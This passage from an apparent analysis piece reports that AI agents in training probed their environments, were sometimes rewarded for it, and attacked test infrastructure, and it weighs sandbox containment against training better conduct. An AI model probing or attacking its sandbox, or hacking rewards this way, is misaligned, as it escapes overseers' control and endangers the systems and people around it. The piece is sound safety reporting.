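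OpenAI found a similar pattern in its own records. During one of the training runs behind the main model, agents probed their surroundings more often as training went on, and sometimes earned rewards for it. Running a model with the instructions and software from the released version of ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

Anthropic has put more emphasis on the model's conduct since its first account in July. By the end of August, it was describing its incidents as a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and recklessness. In September, it added that Claude should behave appropriately even when other layers of protection fail.

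Each side is right about a different decision. A team about to start a test doesn't have time to retrain the model, but it can close a connection, so it should plan for containment first. A developer deciding how to train the next model should treat the attacks as failures of the model's conduct, because customers will give that model internet access on purpose.

The two problems also affect each other. The safety margin a sandbox needs depends on the model inside it, because a well-behaved agent doesn't trigger most of the sandbox's flaws, while one that has learned to cheat tests the barrier thousands of times. Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most incidents like its own, but that this may not hold as models become stronger.
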